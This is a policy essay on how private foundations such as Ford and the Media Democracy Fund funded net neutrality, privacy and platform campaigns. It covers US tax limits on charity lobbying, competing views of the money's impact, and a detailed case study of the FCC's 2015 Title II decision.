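# What Foundation-Funded Campaigns on Net Neutrality, Privacy and Platforms Suggest for AI Policy

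## How foundations pay for campaigns to change technology law

A private foundation is a charity, usually funded by one donor or family, that makes grants to other organisations. Since the 1990s a handful of foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Open Society Foundations, have paid for much of the work on internet law by public-interest groups in the United States and Europe. People disagree about what this money achieved, and the newer donors now paying for campaigns about the risks of artificial intelligence have reason to ask what worked.

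Foundations have spent little compared with the companies on the other side. After US regulators adopted net neutrality rules in February 2015, the Ford Foundation said in *Proud to support net neutrality* that it had given about $4 million a year over ten years to groups working on the issue, while internet providers had spent tens of millions a year. Ford gave this figure in its own defence, in response to press reports that it thought misrepresented its role, and the figure covers whole organisations whose staff also did other work. Five foundations that formed a partnership called NetGain (Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Open Society and Mozilla) were together spending about $50 million a year on internet and technology issues of every kind, according to the Ford Foundation's *Leading foundations join together to launch initiative*.

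### What the campaigns are about

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider must not block, slow or charge extra for particular lawful traffic. A cable company that slowed a rival's video service would breach it. In the United States, the fight has centred on whether the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and cable companies, should treat internet access as a common-carrier service like the telephone, which has to carry everyone's traffic on equal terms.

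Data privacy law governs what personal information companies and public bodies may collect, how long they may keep it, and whom they may pass it to. Much of it has relied on "notice and choice", under which a firm tells people about its data practices and leaves them to agree or refuse. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further. Bernholz, Ozer and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Advocacy*, credit decades of advocacy with helping to shape the GDPR, and describe children's rights and digital rights groups ending up on the same side over when minors can consent to data collection.

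Platform accountability covers attempts to make the companies behind social networks, search engines and similar services answer for harm that their products cause or spread. These include imposing legal liability and requiring companies to assess risks or open their systems to outside scrutiny. Advocates often disagree with one another. When British policymakers took up a proposal for a legal "duty of care" on social media companies in 2018 and 2019, Bernholz and colleagues report, children's safety groups largely welcomed it, while some privacy and free-speech groups warned that such a vague duty could increase the harm.

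AI risk advocacy is a looser term. It covers organised efforts to change law or policy on harms from AI, from loss of human control over advanced systems and the use of AI to kill on a mass scale to discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. Campaigners worried about losing control of AI may share little with those worried about biased policing software. The latter group had an early success in 2019, when San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own government from using facial recognition, after a campaign by more than a hundred organisations.

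### From a foundation to a campaign group

Fight for the Future, an American group known for its online campaigns, consists of two legal entities. Fight for the Future itself is a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for "social welfare" organisations. Its sister organisation, the Fight for the Future Education Fund, is a 501(c)(3), the category for charities.

In January 2015 Ford approved a $75,000 grant to the Fight for the Future Education Fund, to last until December. The Ford Foundation's *To raise public awareness about net neutrality* (2015) gives the purpose as public education about net neutrality and the open internet. The grant was under 2 percent of what Ford gave net neutrality groups in an average year, but it equalled about a quarter of the Education Fund's revenue, which was $312,034 in the year to June 2015, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Fight For The Future Education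 Fund*. The charity then owed about $218,000 more than it owned.

Besides giving money directly to groups, foundations work through intermediary funds, which collect money from several funders and pass it on in smaller grants. The best-known example in this field is the Media Democracy Fund, which the arts administrator and foundation consultant Helen Brunner started in 2006. It is legally a project of a larger charity, the New Venture Fund. The Hewlett Foundation's *New Venture Fund* (2014) records $400,000 for it in May 2014, to make grants and to coordinate the groups that received them. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Media Democracy Fund* (2015) records a further $2.25 million in March 2015. The fund's own grants were much smaller, typically about $30,000, according to a March 2018 profile by the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA).

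Fight for the Future also received money this way. *Funding Net Neutrality Advocacy* (Lentz, 2016) lists it among the first grantees of a pooled fund that the Media Democracy Fund set up in 2014 for the net neutrality campaign. Ford could therefore support the group both directly and through a pooled fund to which it contributed.

The pool is attractive partly because it is fast. Brunner told Lentz that her fund could usually move money in two weeks, and in as little as a day or two when necessary. But pooling several funders' money makes it hard to match a given dollar to a given campaign, and so to work out later what a foundation achieved. Intermediaries also depend on funders who may leave. The Ford Foundation's *Tie-off core support for the Media Democracy Fund* (2024) records a closing grant of $350,000 that ended in March 2026.

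The $75,000 was a one-year project grant, which is money for a stated purpose. A group can spend general support as it sees fit, including on rent, lawyers or new campaigns. Ford later gave the Education Fund general support too, with $600,000 for the two years from July 2023, according to the Ford Foundation's *General support to keep the internet open and accessible* (2023). Campaigners tend to prefer general support. In interviews and workshops, advocacy groups told Bernholz and colleagues that long-term and general funding was among their main requests, though the researchers describe their sample as small and unrepresentative.

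### What the tax rules allow

The choice between project grants and general support also has legal consequences, because US tax law limits the use of charitable money for lobbying. Lobbying here means only trying to influence legislation, including ballot measures put to a public vote. *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022), a briefing by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, explains that the restrictions on an organisation's political activity are tighter when the organisation or its donors receive larger tax benefits.

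Private foundations face the tightest limits on lobbying. A foundation that spends money on lobbying owes a tax of 20 percent of the amount, and a further 100 percent if it does not correct the violation. Managers who knowingly approve the spending can owe tax themselves. The same tax applies if the foundation earmarks a grant for lobbying, meaning it has agreed with the recipient, in writing or orally, that the money will be used that way.

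Foundations do not owe the tax on general support. The IRS, the US tax authority, gives an example in *General support grants to public charities*. A charity tells a foundation that it does a little lobbying on mental health law and receives an unrestricted grant. The foundation owes no tax, even though the charity later spends the grant on that lobbying.

Project grants can also escape the tax on lobbying, up to a point. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) gives the example of a charity planning a project costing $200,000, including $20,000 for lobbying. A foundation may give up to the remaining $180,000, and the money for lobbying must come from elsewhere. If the foundation gives the full $200,000, then $20,000 counts as a taxable expenditure, and the 20 percent tax comes to $4,000. The foundation may rely on the charity's budget unless it has reason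 to doubt it, so it does not owe tax the first time the charity lobbies more than planned. If it learns of the overspending and keeps paying, it can owe tax on the next instalment.

Intermediaries need this second route because a foundation cannot give general support to a project housed inside another charity, as Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023) explains. Even a grant with "core support" in its title, like Ford's to the Media Democracy Fund, therefore has to follow the rule for projects. Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on advocacy law, adds that many funders ban lobbying in their project grants although the law does not require them to.

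Next comes the charity that receives the money. A 501(c)(3) public charity may lobby, so long as lobbying is "no substantial part" of what it does. That phrase is vague, and courts have not made it much clearer: one found lobbying substantial at 16 to 20 percent of spending, while another let through a charity whose lobbying made up less than 5 percent of its activities. Most charities can opt instead for a test in plain dollars, which allows a falling percentage of each successive slice of the year's spending. For a charity that spends $2 million a year the sum goes like this:

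| Slice of annual spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2,000,000 | 12.5% | $250,000 |

A charity may spend no more than a quarter of the total, here $62,500, on grass roots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators about a particular bill. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and one that normally spends more than one and a half times its limit, measured over four years, loses its tax exemption. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* also lists a ceiling of $1 million, which a charity reaches at $17 million of spending. Congress fixed these amounts in 1976, and they do not rise with inflation.

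The Education Fund spent $324,476 in the year to June 2015. Under the dollar test, it could have spent about $65,000 on lobbying, including only about $16,000 on asking the public to call Congress, the work Fight for the Future is known for. The limit is less restrictive than it seems, because the test counts dollars and an email to a million supporters costs very little. Still, the limit helps explain why the group has a second arm alongside the Education Fund.

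A 501(c)(4) has no cap on lobbying, which the IRS confirms may be its sole activity. It may also take part in election campaigns as long as they are not its main activity, whereas charities may not take part at all (Chung, 2024, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). However, donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. Fight for the Future tells its supporters that it is a 501(c)(4) so that it can run campaigns aimed at Congress, and that anyone who wants a deduction should give to the Education Fund. Foundations have a further reason to prefer the charity, because under a 2004 IRS letter they must put a no-lobbying clause in any grant agreement with a group other than a public charity. That clause removes most of the reason to fund a 501(c)(4).

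### Why agency rules are the easiest law to fund

All these limits concern legislation. They do not cover regulations, because an agency that writes regulations is applying a law the legislature has already passed. *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, in the federal government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), gives the example of a state that passes a law requiring day care providers to hold licences. If an organisation sends the responsible agency a detailed set of proposed rules a week later, the letter does not count as lobbying.

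Alliance for Justice's *Administrative Advocacy* explains that a charity may spend as much as it likes on pressing an agency, and that a foundation may earmark money for that work or write to the agency itself. Urging the FCC to adopt a net neutrality rule does not count as lobbying, and neither does asking a million people to write to the FCC. Urging Congress to pass a net neutrality bill does count, as does backing a city ordinance like San Francisco's, because a city council is treated as a legislature.

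The rules treat voters as legislators when they decide a ballot measure, so an advertisement asking them to vote yes is direct lobbying. The charity with the $250,000 cap could spend all of it on such advertisements, but only $62,500 on asking the same people to call Congress about a bill.

Foundation money therefore seems to flow most easily towards agency rules, which a new majority at the agency can undo. This is an inference from the tax code, and there are reasons to doubt that funders behaved this way. Foundations can lawfully strengthen a group that lobbies by giving it general support, and few people would call a 20 percent cap on lobbying crippling for a small charity. Much legislative work is also uncapped. For example, a charity's newsletter that praises a pending bill and recommends its passage does not count as lobbying the public, as long as it does not prompt readers to act.

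The net neutrality campaign alone can't show whether tax rules steer foundation money toward agencies and away from legislation, because advocates had another reason to focus on the FCC. In January 2014 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's earlier rules and the FCC opened a new proceeding, so advocates would have gone there regardless of the tax code. Privacy and platform accountability are a better test because many campaigns in those fields sought statutes and ballot measures. If tax rules steer the money, foundations in those fields should mainly fund research, lawsuits and complaints to regulators, while individual donors or 501(c)(4) groups pay for campaigns to pass bills. If foundation grantees led the fights over statutes as readily as they led the one at the FCC, the tax rules matter much less than their text suggests.

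## Four readings of what the foundation money achieved

Rules about what foundations may fund matter only if the funding changes something, and people who have studied the same campaigns disagree about whether it did. Helen Brunner of the Media Democracy Fund believes the campaigns succeeded because of years of patient funding. Conservative watchdogs believe the money manufactured public demand. Recent histories of the field suggest a third view, that the money favoured work on some harms and some people over others. Political scientists' research on lobbying suggests that the money made little difference.

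### Years of patient funding won

In the interview with Lentz, Brunner argued that telephone and cable companies will always have more money than public-interest groups and better access to officials, so a group that works only on officials in Washington will lose. It needs what she calls an inside-outside strategy, in which lawyers and lobbyists argue with officials while organisers put public pressure on the same officials. No organisation can do all of this alone, and groups that don't trust one another can't coordinate quickly. In her view, a funder who wants to win should therefore support many kinds of group well before an opportunity appears, and pay for someone to connect them.

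Her own fund started slowly. A foundation that was closing down gave her $250,000 on condition that she raise three times as much, which took more than two years and 11 funders. Community organisers then taught her that a grant for staff to work on an unfamiliar issue was not enough, because people needed to hear about it from messengers who shared their concerns. So she funded a national network of local groups. For the net neutrality campaign, her staff sorted the field into groups that could already do the work, those that could do it well with another $50,000, and those that had no experience but spoke for people the campaign lacked. The groups then worked in clusters (online organisers, civil rights groups, lawyers, academics, businesses), each in its own way, and met weekly to share information.

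If Brunner is right, groups with a long record of support should achieve more than newcomers with the same money, and skills learned in one campaign should carry over to the next. A well-funded, well-coordinated field that still lost would be evidence against her view. So would a victory that was soon reversed, because she says patient funding produces lasting change.

Brunner's way of counting makes the claim hard to test, though. She put the fund's spending on net neutrality since January 2014 at about $5 million, but said that "in some ways" the true figure was its entire budget since 2006, because capacity accumulates. If every grant contributes to every later win, no grant can be judged a failure. She was also describing her own success, and her interviewer was a former colleague in philanthropy.

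### The money manufactured the demand

Brunner's conservative critics agree with her that the money worked, but object to what it bought. An agency that invites public comment treats the comments as a sign of what the public wants and outside research as an independent check on its thinking. If the same donors pay for the research and for the people who organise the comments, officials mistake those donors' views for broad, independent support.

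John Fund of the *Wall Street Journal* argued in December 2010 that the net neutrality movement paid for research that backed its views, paid activists to promote it, saw its allies take posts at the FCC, and then paid for the research the FCC used to evaluate the original research (reproduced in Independent Women's *The String Pullers in Internet Regulation*, 2010). Ron Arnold called the result a "manufactured constituency" in his Washington Examiner column, *Who created the phony mass movement for net neutrality?* Capital Research Center's *Net Neutrality's Dark Funders* likewise concludes that activists on the "professional Left", not everyday Americans, did the work.

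The Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, has compiled many of the figures on funded groups' part in the net neutrality debate. *Soros, Ford Foundations ‘Lavish’ $196 Million to Push Internet Regulations* (2015), published on its NewsBusters website, lists at least 32 Ford or Open Society grantees among the signatories of a single letter to the FCC's chairman, and at least five people who moved from funded groups into key posts at the White House or the FCC. A month later, the center's *FCC Cites Groups Funded by Soros, Ford Foundations 206 Times* (2015) reported 206 citations of funded groups in the FCC's new rules. Ford's president, Darren Walker, helped the critics' case when he told a February 2015 gathering that the FCC plan was "the direct consequence of the tireless efforts" of many people in the room.

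All this shows that the groups shared funders and that officials listened to them. The citation count would be more informative alongside the same count for the internet providers, whose filings the FCC also had to consider. The argument also depends on the premise that the public would not have cared without the payments, and none of the counts support that. Capital Research Center reports that one group, Demand Progress, drove 700,000 comments and 300,000 phone calls to the FCC. It treats these figures as proof of orchestration, while Brunner would treat them as proof of public power. Someone who writes to the FCC through an advocacy group's web form may have held the opinion for years.

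Scholars confirm that the groups stirred people to take part. *Wonkish Populism in Media Advocacy* (2016), a study of the FCC's 2009–2010 proceeding, describes how they combined policy insiders' technical language with anti-establishment rhetoric to draw the public into an obscure procedure. But prompting people to act on an opinion is different from inventing the opinion. The best test would be surveys by pollsters with no stake in the result. If large majorities supported net neutrality, including people whom no campaign had reached, the critics would be wrong that the campaigns invented the demand, even if they were right about the money. If support collapsed once people heard the other side, or faded when the grants stopped, the critics' claim would be more plausible.

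### The money favoured some harms over others

Nicole Ozer and Laura Moy have both worked as advocates in this field, and both argue that it has served some people better than others. Neither treats funders as the main cause of this. The case against the funders is an inference from Ozer's and Moy's histories of the field.

In *Disaggregating Digital Rights*, Moy distinguishes advocacy for civil rights from advocacy for civil liberties. Civil rights groups seek fairness and equality, sometimes by giving government more power, while civil liberties groups usually want to limit government and leave individuals free. Moy finds that advocates on information policy have swung between the two since the 1950s, and that campaigns are weaker when the two camps are divided. She traces the tension to technology. Broadcasting was scarce and expensive, which invited regulation to share it fairly, while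 the early internet appeared open and abundant, which made equality seem less of a problem.

*Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (Ozer, 2025) asks why American privacy law relies so heavily on notice and choice. Ozer shows that lawyers and activists were already calling for firm limits on what governments and companies could collect in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Privacy appealed both to civil rights activists, who were under government surveillance, and to rich people, who resented having to report their finances. By the mid-1970s, she argues, the movements behind stronger laws had lost power and their political routes were blocked. The procedural laws that followed leave individuals to protect themselves, which is hardest for those with the least power to refuse.

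Foundations matter to this argument because they choose which groups to fund, and those groups choose which harms to work on. If no funded group works on a harm, there is nobody to draft a bill on it or raise it in negotiations. If foundations mostly backed groups that thought in terms of individual freedom, the resulting laws would suit people who are well placed to exercise choices. Brunner's recollections lend this some support. She told Lentz that when she started, community groups working on media issues were scattered and short of money, and their grants were not part of any larger strategy.

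Yet Ford had set up a fund for such groups in 2003. Ozer also dates the wrong turn in privacy law to the mid-1970s, about twenty years before foundations began paying for much of the work on internet law. Their money can't have caused that turn, though it may have helped to keep the law from changing afterwards.

If funders set the agenda, their grants should have changed before advocates' work did. Moy dates advocates' recent return to civil rights to 2013 and ties it to police killings of Black people, the acquittal of George Zimmerman, and growing academic concern about data-driven discrimination. If the grants changed only after that, the funders were following the advocates.

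### The money mattered little

Famous campaigns are poor evidence about lobbying, because people remember them for being unusual. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) tried to avoid this problem by choosing their cases at random. They drew organisations from the reports that lobbyists file with Congress, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each one which federal issue they had most recently worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, grouped everyone who wanted the same result into a "side", and followed each issue for about four years.

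After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues. It had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27. Money was a poor predictor of who won. Where the two sides could be compared, the side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent of the issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47 percent. Resources explain less than five percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, according to the publisher's summary of the book.

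The president mattered far more. The administration pushed for change on 12 issues, and significant change followed within four years on eight of them. It defended existing policy on 18 issues, and significant change came on only three.

A campaign can have strong backing and still lose. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes an attempt to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills. Almost 100 groups and a well-connected lobbying firm supported the attempt, and it had no organised opponents. The House passed the bill with two votes against. The Senate had other priorities that year, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that made the tax cut affordable had gone.

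The argument Baumgartner and colleagues make extends easily to foundations, though they did not study them. If companies with far larger budgets cannot reliably buy the policies they want, a few million dollars a year in grants is unlikely to do so. On this view, outcomes should follow elections, court rulings, crises and the interests of powerful businesses, and two campaigns with similar funding should fare differently under different presidents. The clearest evidence against it would be an official who opposed a policy and then adopted it under pressure from funded advocates, with no election or court ruling in between to explain the change.

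The study supports a weaker conclusion than its headline numbers alone would. Baumgartner and colleagues think money's effect is hard to see because wealthy groups provoke wealthy opponents, rich and poor groups often work on the same side, and existing policy already reflects what the wealthy won earlier. When they compared each side's resources with its opponents', they found an effect over the first two years. Moving a side that wanted change from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised its chance of at least modest success from 17 to 32 percent. The effect had vanished after four years, but many funders would still value nearly doubling their chance of success in the first two.

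The sides were also evenly matched on most issues, with a large imbalance on only 19. Seven of those favoured the defenders of existing policy, who won six of them. Foundation money may be part of what keeps public-interest groups from being outmatched like this. If so, it could be essential to a win without being correlated with winning.

The method is also a poor fit for foundation grants. Its spending figures use the legal definition of lobbying, which excludes appeals to the public and comments filed with agencies, and these make up much of what foundations pay for. The researchers acknowledge that they may have undercounted issues fought only in agencies or courts. A four-year window is also too short to capture the slow growth of a field, which Brunner describes.

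### Why one grant's effect is so hard to prove

To know what a grant achieved, a funder has to know what would have happened without it. An evaluator of a job-training programme can estimate this by comparing people who took the course with similar people who did not. Teles and Schmitt (2011), in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, argue that no such comparison works for advocacy. Many groups push for the same law at once, and each has reason to exaggerate its part. Long periods of inaction end without warning. Opponents adapt, and a tactic such as flooding Congress with phone calls becomes less effective once everyone uses it.

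Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns that came to a head around 2010. Advocates of health care reform and advocates of a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions both prepared for a decade or more, spent heavily and recruited business support. Congress passed the health law, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They think the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck". The comparison is a problem for Brunner's reading, since the climate campaigners also had patience, money and a shared strategy. It also gives reason to doubt that the climate bill's defeat shows the money was wasted.

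They advise funders to make many grants, accept that most will fail, and judge the whole portfolio rather than single grants. That judgement should cover as long a period as possible and include whether the laws the grants helped to pass survive. Funders should also judge organisations by how well they adapt, relying on staff who know the politics of the issue well. In an interview years later, published as Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Preparation puts a bullet in the gun, but mostly chance decides when it fires, which is why people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

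Others writing in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* disagreed. One reply argued that evaluators can be more rigorous than this, and *Assessing Advocacy* gives funders nine conditions to check before choosing a project, from effective champions to favourable timing. A checklist can help a funder choose better projects, but it can't show afterwards whether a grant made the difference. The portfolio approach also has a weakness, because a funder can excuse almost any run of failures by saying that the successes are still to come. Researchers can still find partial evidence of a grant's effect. They can establish when officials changed their minds, what had just happened, and whether a decisive step was one that only a grant had paid for.

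### Where the views part

Brunner and the Capital Research Center agree on whether the money changed the law, and both disagree with the lobbying research. They disagree with each other about whether the public sincerely held the views it expressed.

Whether a law lasts is a separate question. Baumgartner and colleagues found that existing policy is hard to shift, and a new law becomes existing policy once it passes. Agency rules may not be as well protected. The Clinton administration issued sweeping rules on workplace injuries after the November 2000 election, and Congress revoked them soon after George W. Bush took office. Brunner would expect a strong field to defend its gains or win them back. If the critics are right that a rule had no real public support, few people should protest when it is revoked. Ozer gives a reason not to treat survival as success, since she considers notice and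 choice a failure even though it has lasted for five decades.

Brunner's testimony is mixed on who chose the harms. She told Lentz that advocates should normally set their own goals. But she also said that she "put [her] foot down" when many groups were ready to accept a compromise on net neutrality, and that doing so broke the usual etiquette for funders. She thinks the outcome vindicated her, but someone who worries about funders' influence could cite the same episode.

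The dispute over whether the source of the money matters is partly about openness. Capital Research Center complains that the Media Democracy Fund files no tax return of its own, so outsiders struggle to see who is paying. But payment alone does not make a view insincere. Phone companies paid for the whole campaign against the phone tax and recruited consumer and Mexican American groups to join it, and Baumgartner and colleagues report that those groups agreed the tax hurt the people they represented. The source of the money also affects how far to trust the evidence. *Score Another One for the Internet* (2015), a Harvard study of the net neutrality debate, had funding from Ford and Open Society, which also funded the campaign, so it is not independent evidence that the campaign was genuine.

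## Did foundation money win the 2015 net neutrality rules?

Grant-funded groups have a good claim to some of the credit for FCC chairman Tom Wheeler's early shift toward a stronger net neutrality rule, and a weaker claim to the final result. If an official drops his own policy under pressure from funded advocates, and no election or court ruling explains the change, the advocates probably mattered. Wheeler comes close to fitting that description. He had earlier led the lobbying groups of both the cable and the mobile phone industries, and in April 2014 he planned a weak rule. By September the FCC was working on a much stronger one. But it adopted the strongest version only on 26 February 2015, after midterm elections had gone badly for President Obama's party and Obama had publicly asked for it.

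### Two legal routes and a compromise

US communications law puts telephone lines and similar "telecommunications services" under Title II of the Communications Act, which makes their operators common carriers. It regulates "information services" much more lightly. Between 2001 and 2005 the FCC classified broadband as an information service, and the Supreme Court ruled that the law allowed this but didn't require it. In 2010 the FCC imposed net neutrality rules without reclassifying broadband. Verizon sued, and on 14 January 2014 a federal appeals court struck down the central rules. *Score Another One for the Internet* explains that the court objected to their legal basis, not their substance. The FCC could not treat companies as common carriers while classifying them as something else.

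The ruling left the FCC two ways to write new rules. It could leave broadband's classification unchanged and rely on Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which tells it to encourage the spread of advanced networks. The court accepted Section 706 as a source of authority, but rules under it could not impose common carriage, so the FCC couldn't put a blanket ban on selling faster delivery to some websites. Alternatively, the FCC could reclassify broadband under Title II and ban blocking, slowing and paid "fast lanes" outright. Those rules would be easier to defend in court but would face much more political opposition, because Title II would also subject broadband to the rest of telephone regulation, including price controls, unless the FCC waived those parts. An earlier chairman, Julius Genachowski, had proposed a version of reclassification in May 2010 but backed down when members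 of Congress from both parties opposed him.

Several proposals were hybrids, which applied Title II to only part of an internet provider's business. A provider sells households a connection and also carries traffic to them from websites such as film-streaming services. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, suggested applying Title II only to providers' dealings with websites. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, and Tim Wu, the law professor who coined the term "net neutrality", submitted similar plans. A hybrid offered the FCC a way to police fast lanes without regulating every home subscription like a phone line.

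### How Wheeler moved

In January 2014 Marvin Ammori, a longtime net neutrality advocate who also advised technology companies, thought the cause was hopeless. Nextgov's *How a Ragtag Band of Activists Won the Battle for Net Neutrality* (2015) gives the fullest account of what changed, drawing on interviews with FCC officials, industry figures and advocates on both sides.

In April Wheeler said he would avoid Title II and require only that providers handle traffic in a "commercially reasonable" way. Demand Progress, Fight for the Future and Free Press rallied their supporters by email and social media, and emphasized his past as a lobbyist. Ammori helped write a protest letter, backed at first by a few start-ups and eventually by about 150 companies, including Google, Facebook and Amazon. Waging Nonviolence's *How activism won real net neutrality* (2015) treats the Occupy the FCC protest,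 held around the agency's meeting on 15 May, as a turning point. Wheeler kept his plan at that meeting, but the FCC also asked the public whether it should use Title II instead, a question he had added because of the backlash.

That summer Wheeler visited start-ups and investors in Silicon Valley and New York. Etsy, Kickstarter and Meetup told him that only Title II would protect them. FCC officials said these meetings made him rethink, partly because he saw himself as on the side of small firms. He had once run NABU, a company that delivered data over cable television lines. He said it failed because cable operators refused it access. By September the FCC was looking for a creative way to use Title II.

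On 10 September Fight for the Future, Demand Progress and Free Press staged Internet Slowdown Day. More than 40,000 websites, by the organisers' count, showed visitors a spinning "loading" symbol and urged them to contact officials. On 6 November, just after the midterms, Obama's economic adviser Jeff Zients told Wheeler that the president would announce his own plan. Four days later Obama called for regulating broadband under Title II but waiving its price controls.

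FCC officials insist that Wheeler was already moving toward Title II and that investors' reaction reassured him. Share prices did not plunge after Obama's statement, Verizon's finance chief told investors that Title II "does not influence the way we invest" (he later backtracked), and companies bid about $45 billion for new airwave licences. Wheeler signalled in January that he would follow Obama's plan and announced it on 4 February. The FCC adopted it over the objections of its Republican members, then repealed it in December 2017 by a 3–2 vote, according to Media Impact Funders.

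### What the Media Democracy Fund did

Once Brunner had matched her seed money, her fund made its first grants, totalling $625,000, in December 2006. She designed the Media Action Grassroots Network with two Oakland activists, Malkia Cyril and Jeff Perlstein. Regional "anchor" organisations recruited local groups, and a central hub connected the regions. Some anchors were much stronger than others. The human rights lawyer amalia deloney (who writes her name in lower case) then ran the hub and set up formal procedures for choosing which campaigns to join. Brunner wanted community groups to work with Washington's policy groups as equals, not just appear at press conferences when lawyers needed them.

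Brunner told Lentz that the fund sorted its grantees for the 2014 campaign into clusters, which it called nodes, convened them every week, and paid for many things that no single group would have bought for itself. It hired a communications firm to circulate notes between nodes, writers for groups that had no lawyers, and separate advisers on reaching conservatives and progressives. It helped set up an association of businesses that favoured net neutrality. It also paid 18 Million Rising, which organises Asian Americans and had never had funding for internet policy, to take part.

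The fund held some money back for unexpected needs and could make a grant within days. It also had a 501(c)(4) arm, the Media Democracy Action Fund, to pay for lobbying. The campaign didn't need that arm to file comments with the FCC, but it was also pressing legislators. Fight for the Future built a web page for each of the 535 members of Congress, showing where they stood on net neutrality and what cable companies had given them.

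The Washington groups did not want to take part. They told Brunner that they already met constantly and would take extra money, but did not need a funder to convene them. She thought their fatigue was legitimate, since Ford, Open Society and her own fund had already put them through many meetings, polling projects and trainings. She went ahead because she believed this was the last chance to win. She therefore did more than pay for a campaign that others had planned.

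Brunner and Ammori's circle both took a copyright fight as their model. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate would have given prosecutors and copyright holders new powers against websites suspected of piracy. In January 2012 thousands of sites went dark in protest, and Congress dropped the bills despite strong support from Hollywood. The Media Democracy Fund had started a Copyright Initiative in 2011 to support opponents of the bills. According to *Fight for the Future and Net Neutrality* (Dunham 2016), it was also the first funder of Fight for the Future, which began that year and helped lead the protest. This is the best evidence for Brunner's belief that capacity built in one campaign carries over to the next, although the group's founders had already been running online copyright protests without her.

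The copyright campaign only had to stop Congress from acting, while net neutrality supporters needed the FCC to act. Fight for the Future's co-founder Holmes Wilson told Dunham that keeping members engaged for a year and a half was harder. But the FCC was in one way an easier target than Congress, because three of its five members could adopt a rule and the president's party held three seats.

### How much it cost

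Brunner said her fund spent about $5 million after the January 2014 ruling. Voqal, another grant-maker, gave about $1 million more, in instalments of $765,000 and $265,000. On 7 October, Voqal (2014) offered grants as small as $2,000 for demonstrations, lobby days and testimony at hearings, and the money had run out by 25 November.

Adding Ford's average of $4 million a year over ten years to these sums could count some dollars twice, because Ford was one of the Media Democracy Fund's donors. Ford's money also paid for years of other work, so it can't be treated as the cost of the 2014 campaign. Conservative critics give a far larger total of $196 million from Ford and Open Society.

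Ford's only figure for the other side was "tens of millions" a year spent by internet providers, with no breakdown. Even $20 million, the least that could mean, would be more than three times what the Media Democracy Fund and Voqal together put into the campaign. The providers lost anyway, but the lobbying research suggests that the richer side loses about half the time, so their defeat is little evidence of whether the smaller sum was necessary.

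### Would the FCC have acted without it?

One way to answer this question is to look at what happened just before each change at the FCC and identify which parts grants had helped pay for.

| Change at the FCC | What came before it | Part with foundation support |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014: Wheeler asks about Title II | Calls and protests; letter from about 150 companies | Organising by Free Press, Demand Progress and Fight for the Future |
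| September 2014: the FCC explores a partial use of Title II | Wheeler's meetings with start-ups; John Oliver's broadcast; first wave of comments | Legal arguments by Public Knowledge and Stanford scholars; some comment drives |
| November 2014 to February 2015: full Title II | Midterms; Obama's statement; calm markets | Internet Slowdown Day; continued pressure on Congress and the FCC |

The May concession is the strongest evidence that foundation money made a difference. Nothing else of note had changed since April, and the three groups named in the table were among the first grantees of the fund's 2014 campaign pool. But companies had also signed the letter for commercial reasons, and a question in a consultation document commits an agency to very little.

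The FCC received about 4 million comments, a record, but they are weaker evidence than that number suggests. The Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group, analysed the 800,000 from the first round and traced nearly half to five campaigns: CREDO Action, Battle for the Net, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Daily Kos and Avaaz. Only Battle for the Net, a site that Fight for the Future built, came from the pool's first grantees. Dunham reports that Fight for the Future claims to have channelled a million comments, which would be a quarter of the total.

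In the second round of comments, 60 percent opposed net neutrality, almost all through form letters from one conservative group, American Commitment. Fight for the Future objected that Sunlight's data had left out many comments from its side. Among comments that were not form letters, only about 1 percent opposed net neutrality. Brunner's recollection that "we had 4 million comments" therefore overstates her side's support. Obama and Wheeler also cited the total as public support, either by mistake or because it was convenient.

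John Oliver's HBO segment of 1 June 2014 is the obvious alternative explanation to the grants. He asked viewers to write to the FCC, whose comment system then faltered, and more than 7 million people had watched the clip online by January 2015. But the response was several times larger in mid-July than in June. By then the advocacy groups were pushing hard and a deadline was near, and either could explain the difference. Oliver also joined an argument that campaigners had been making loudly since April, and the consultation was already open. Without the campaigners, he would probably have had a smaller issue to take up.

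Technology firms had money and lobbyists, and their support might have made foundations unnecessary, but the giants did little after signing the letter. Google's Eric Schmidt reportedly urged the White House to side with the big companies. Wheeler's officials credited smaller firms, which Ammori had organised and briefed. These firms would have disliked fast lanes with or without a foundation, but they needed a reason to insist on Title II in particular. Much of the legal case for it came from Public Knowledge and from Barbara van Schewick's centre at Stanford, both grantees of the campaign pool.

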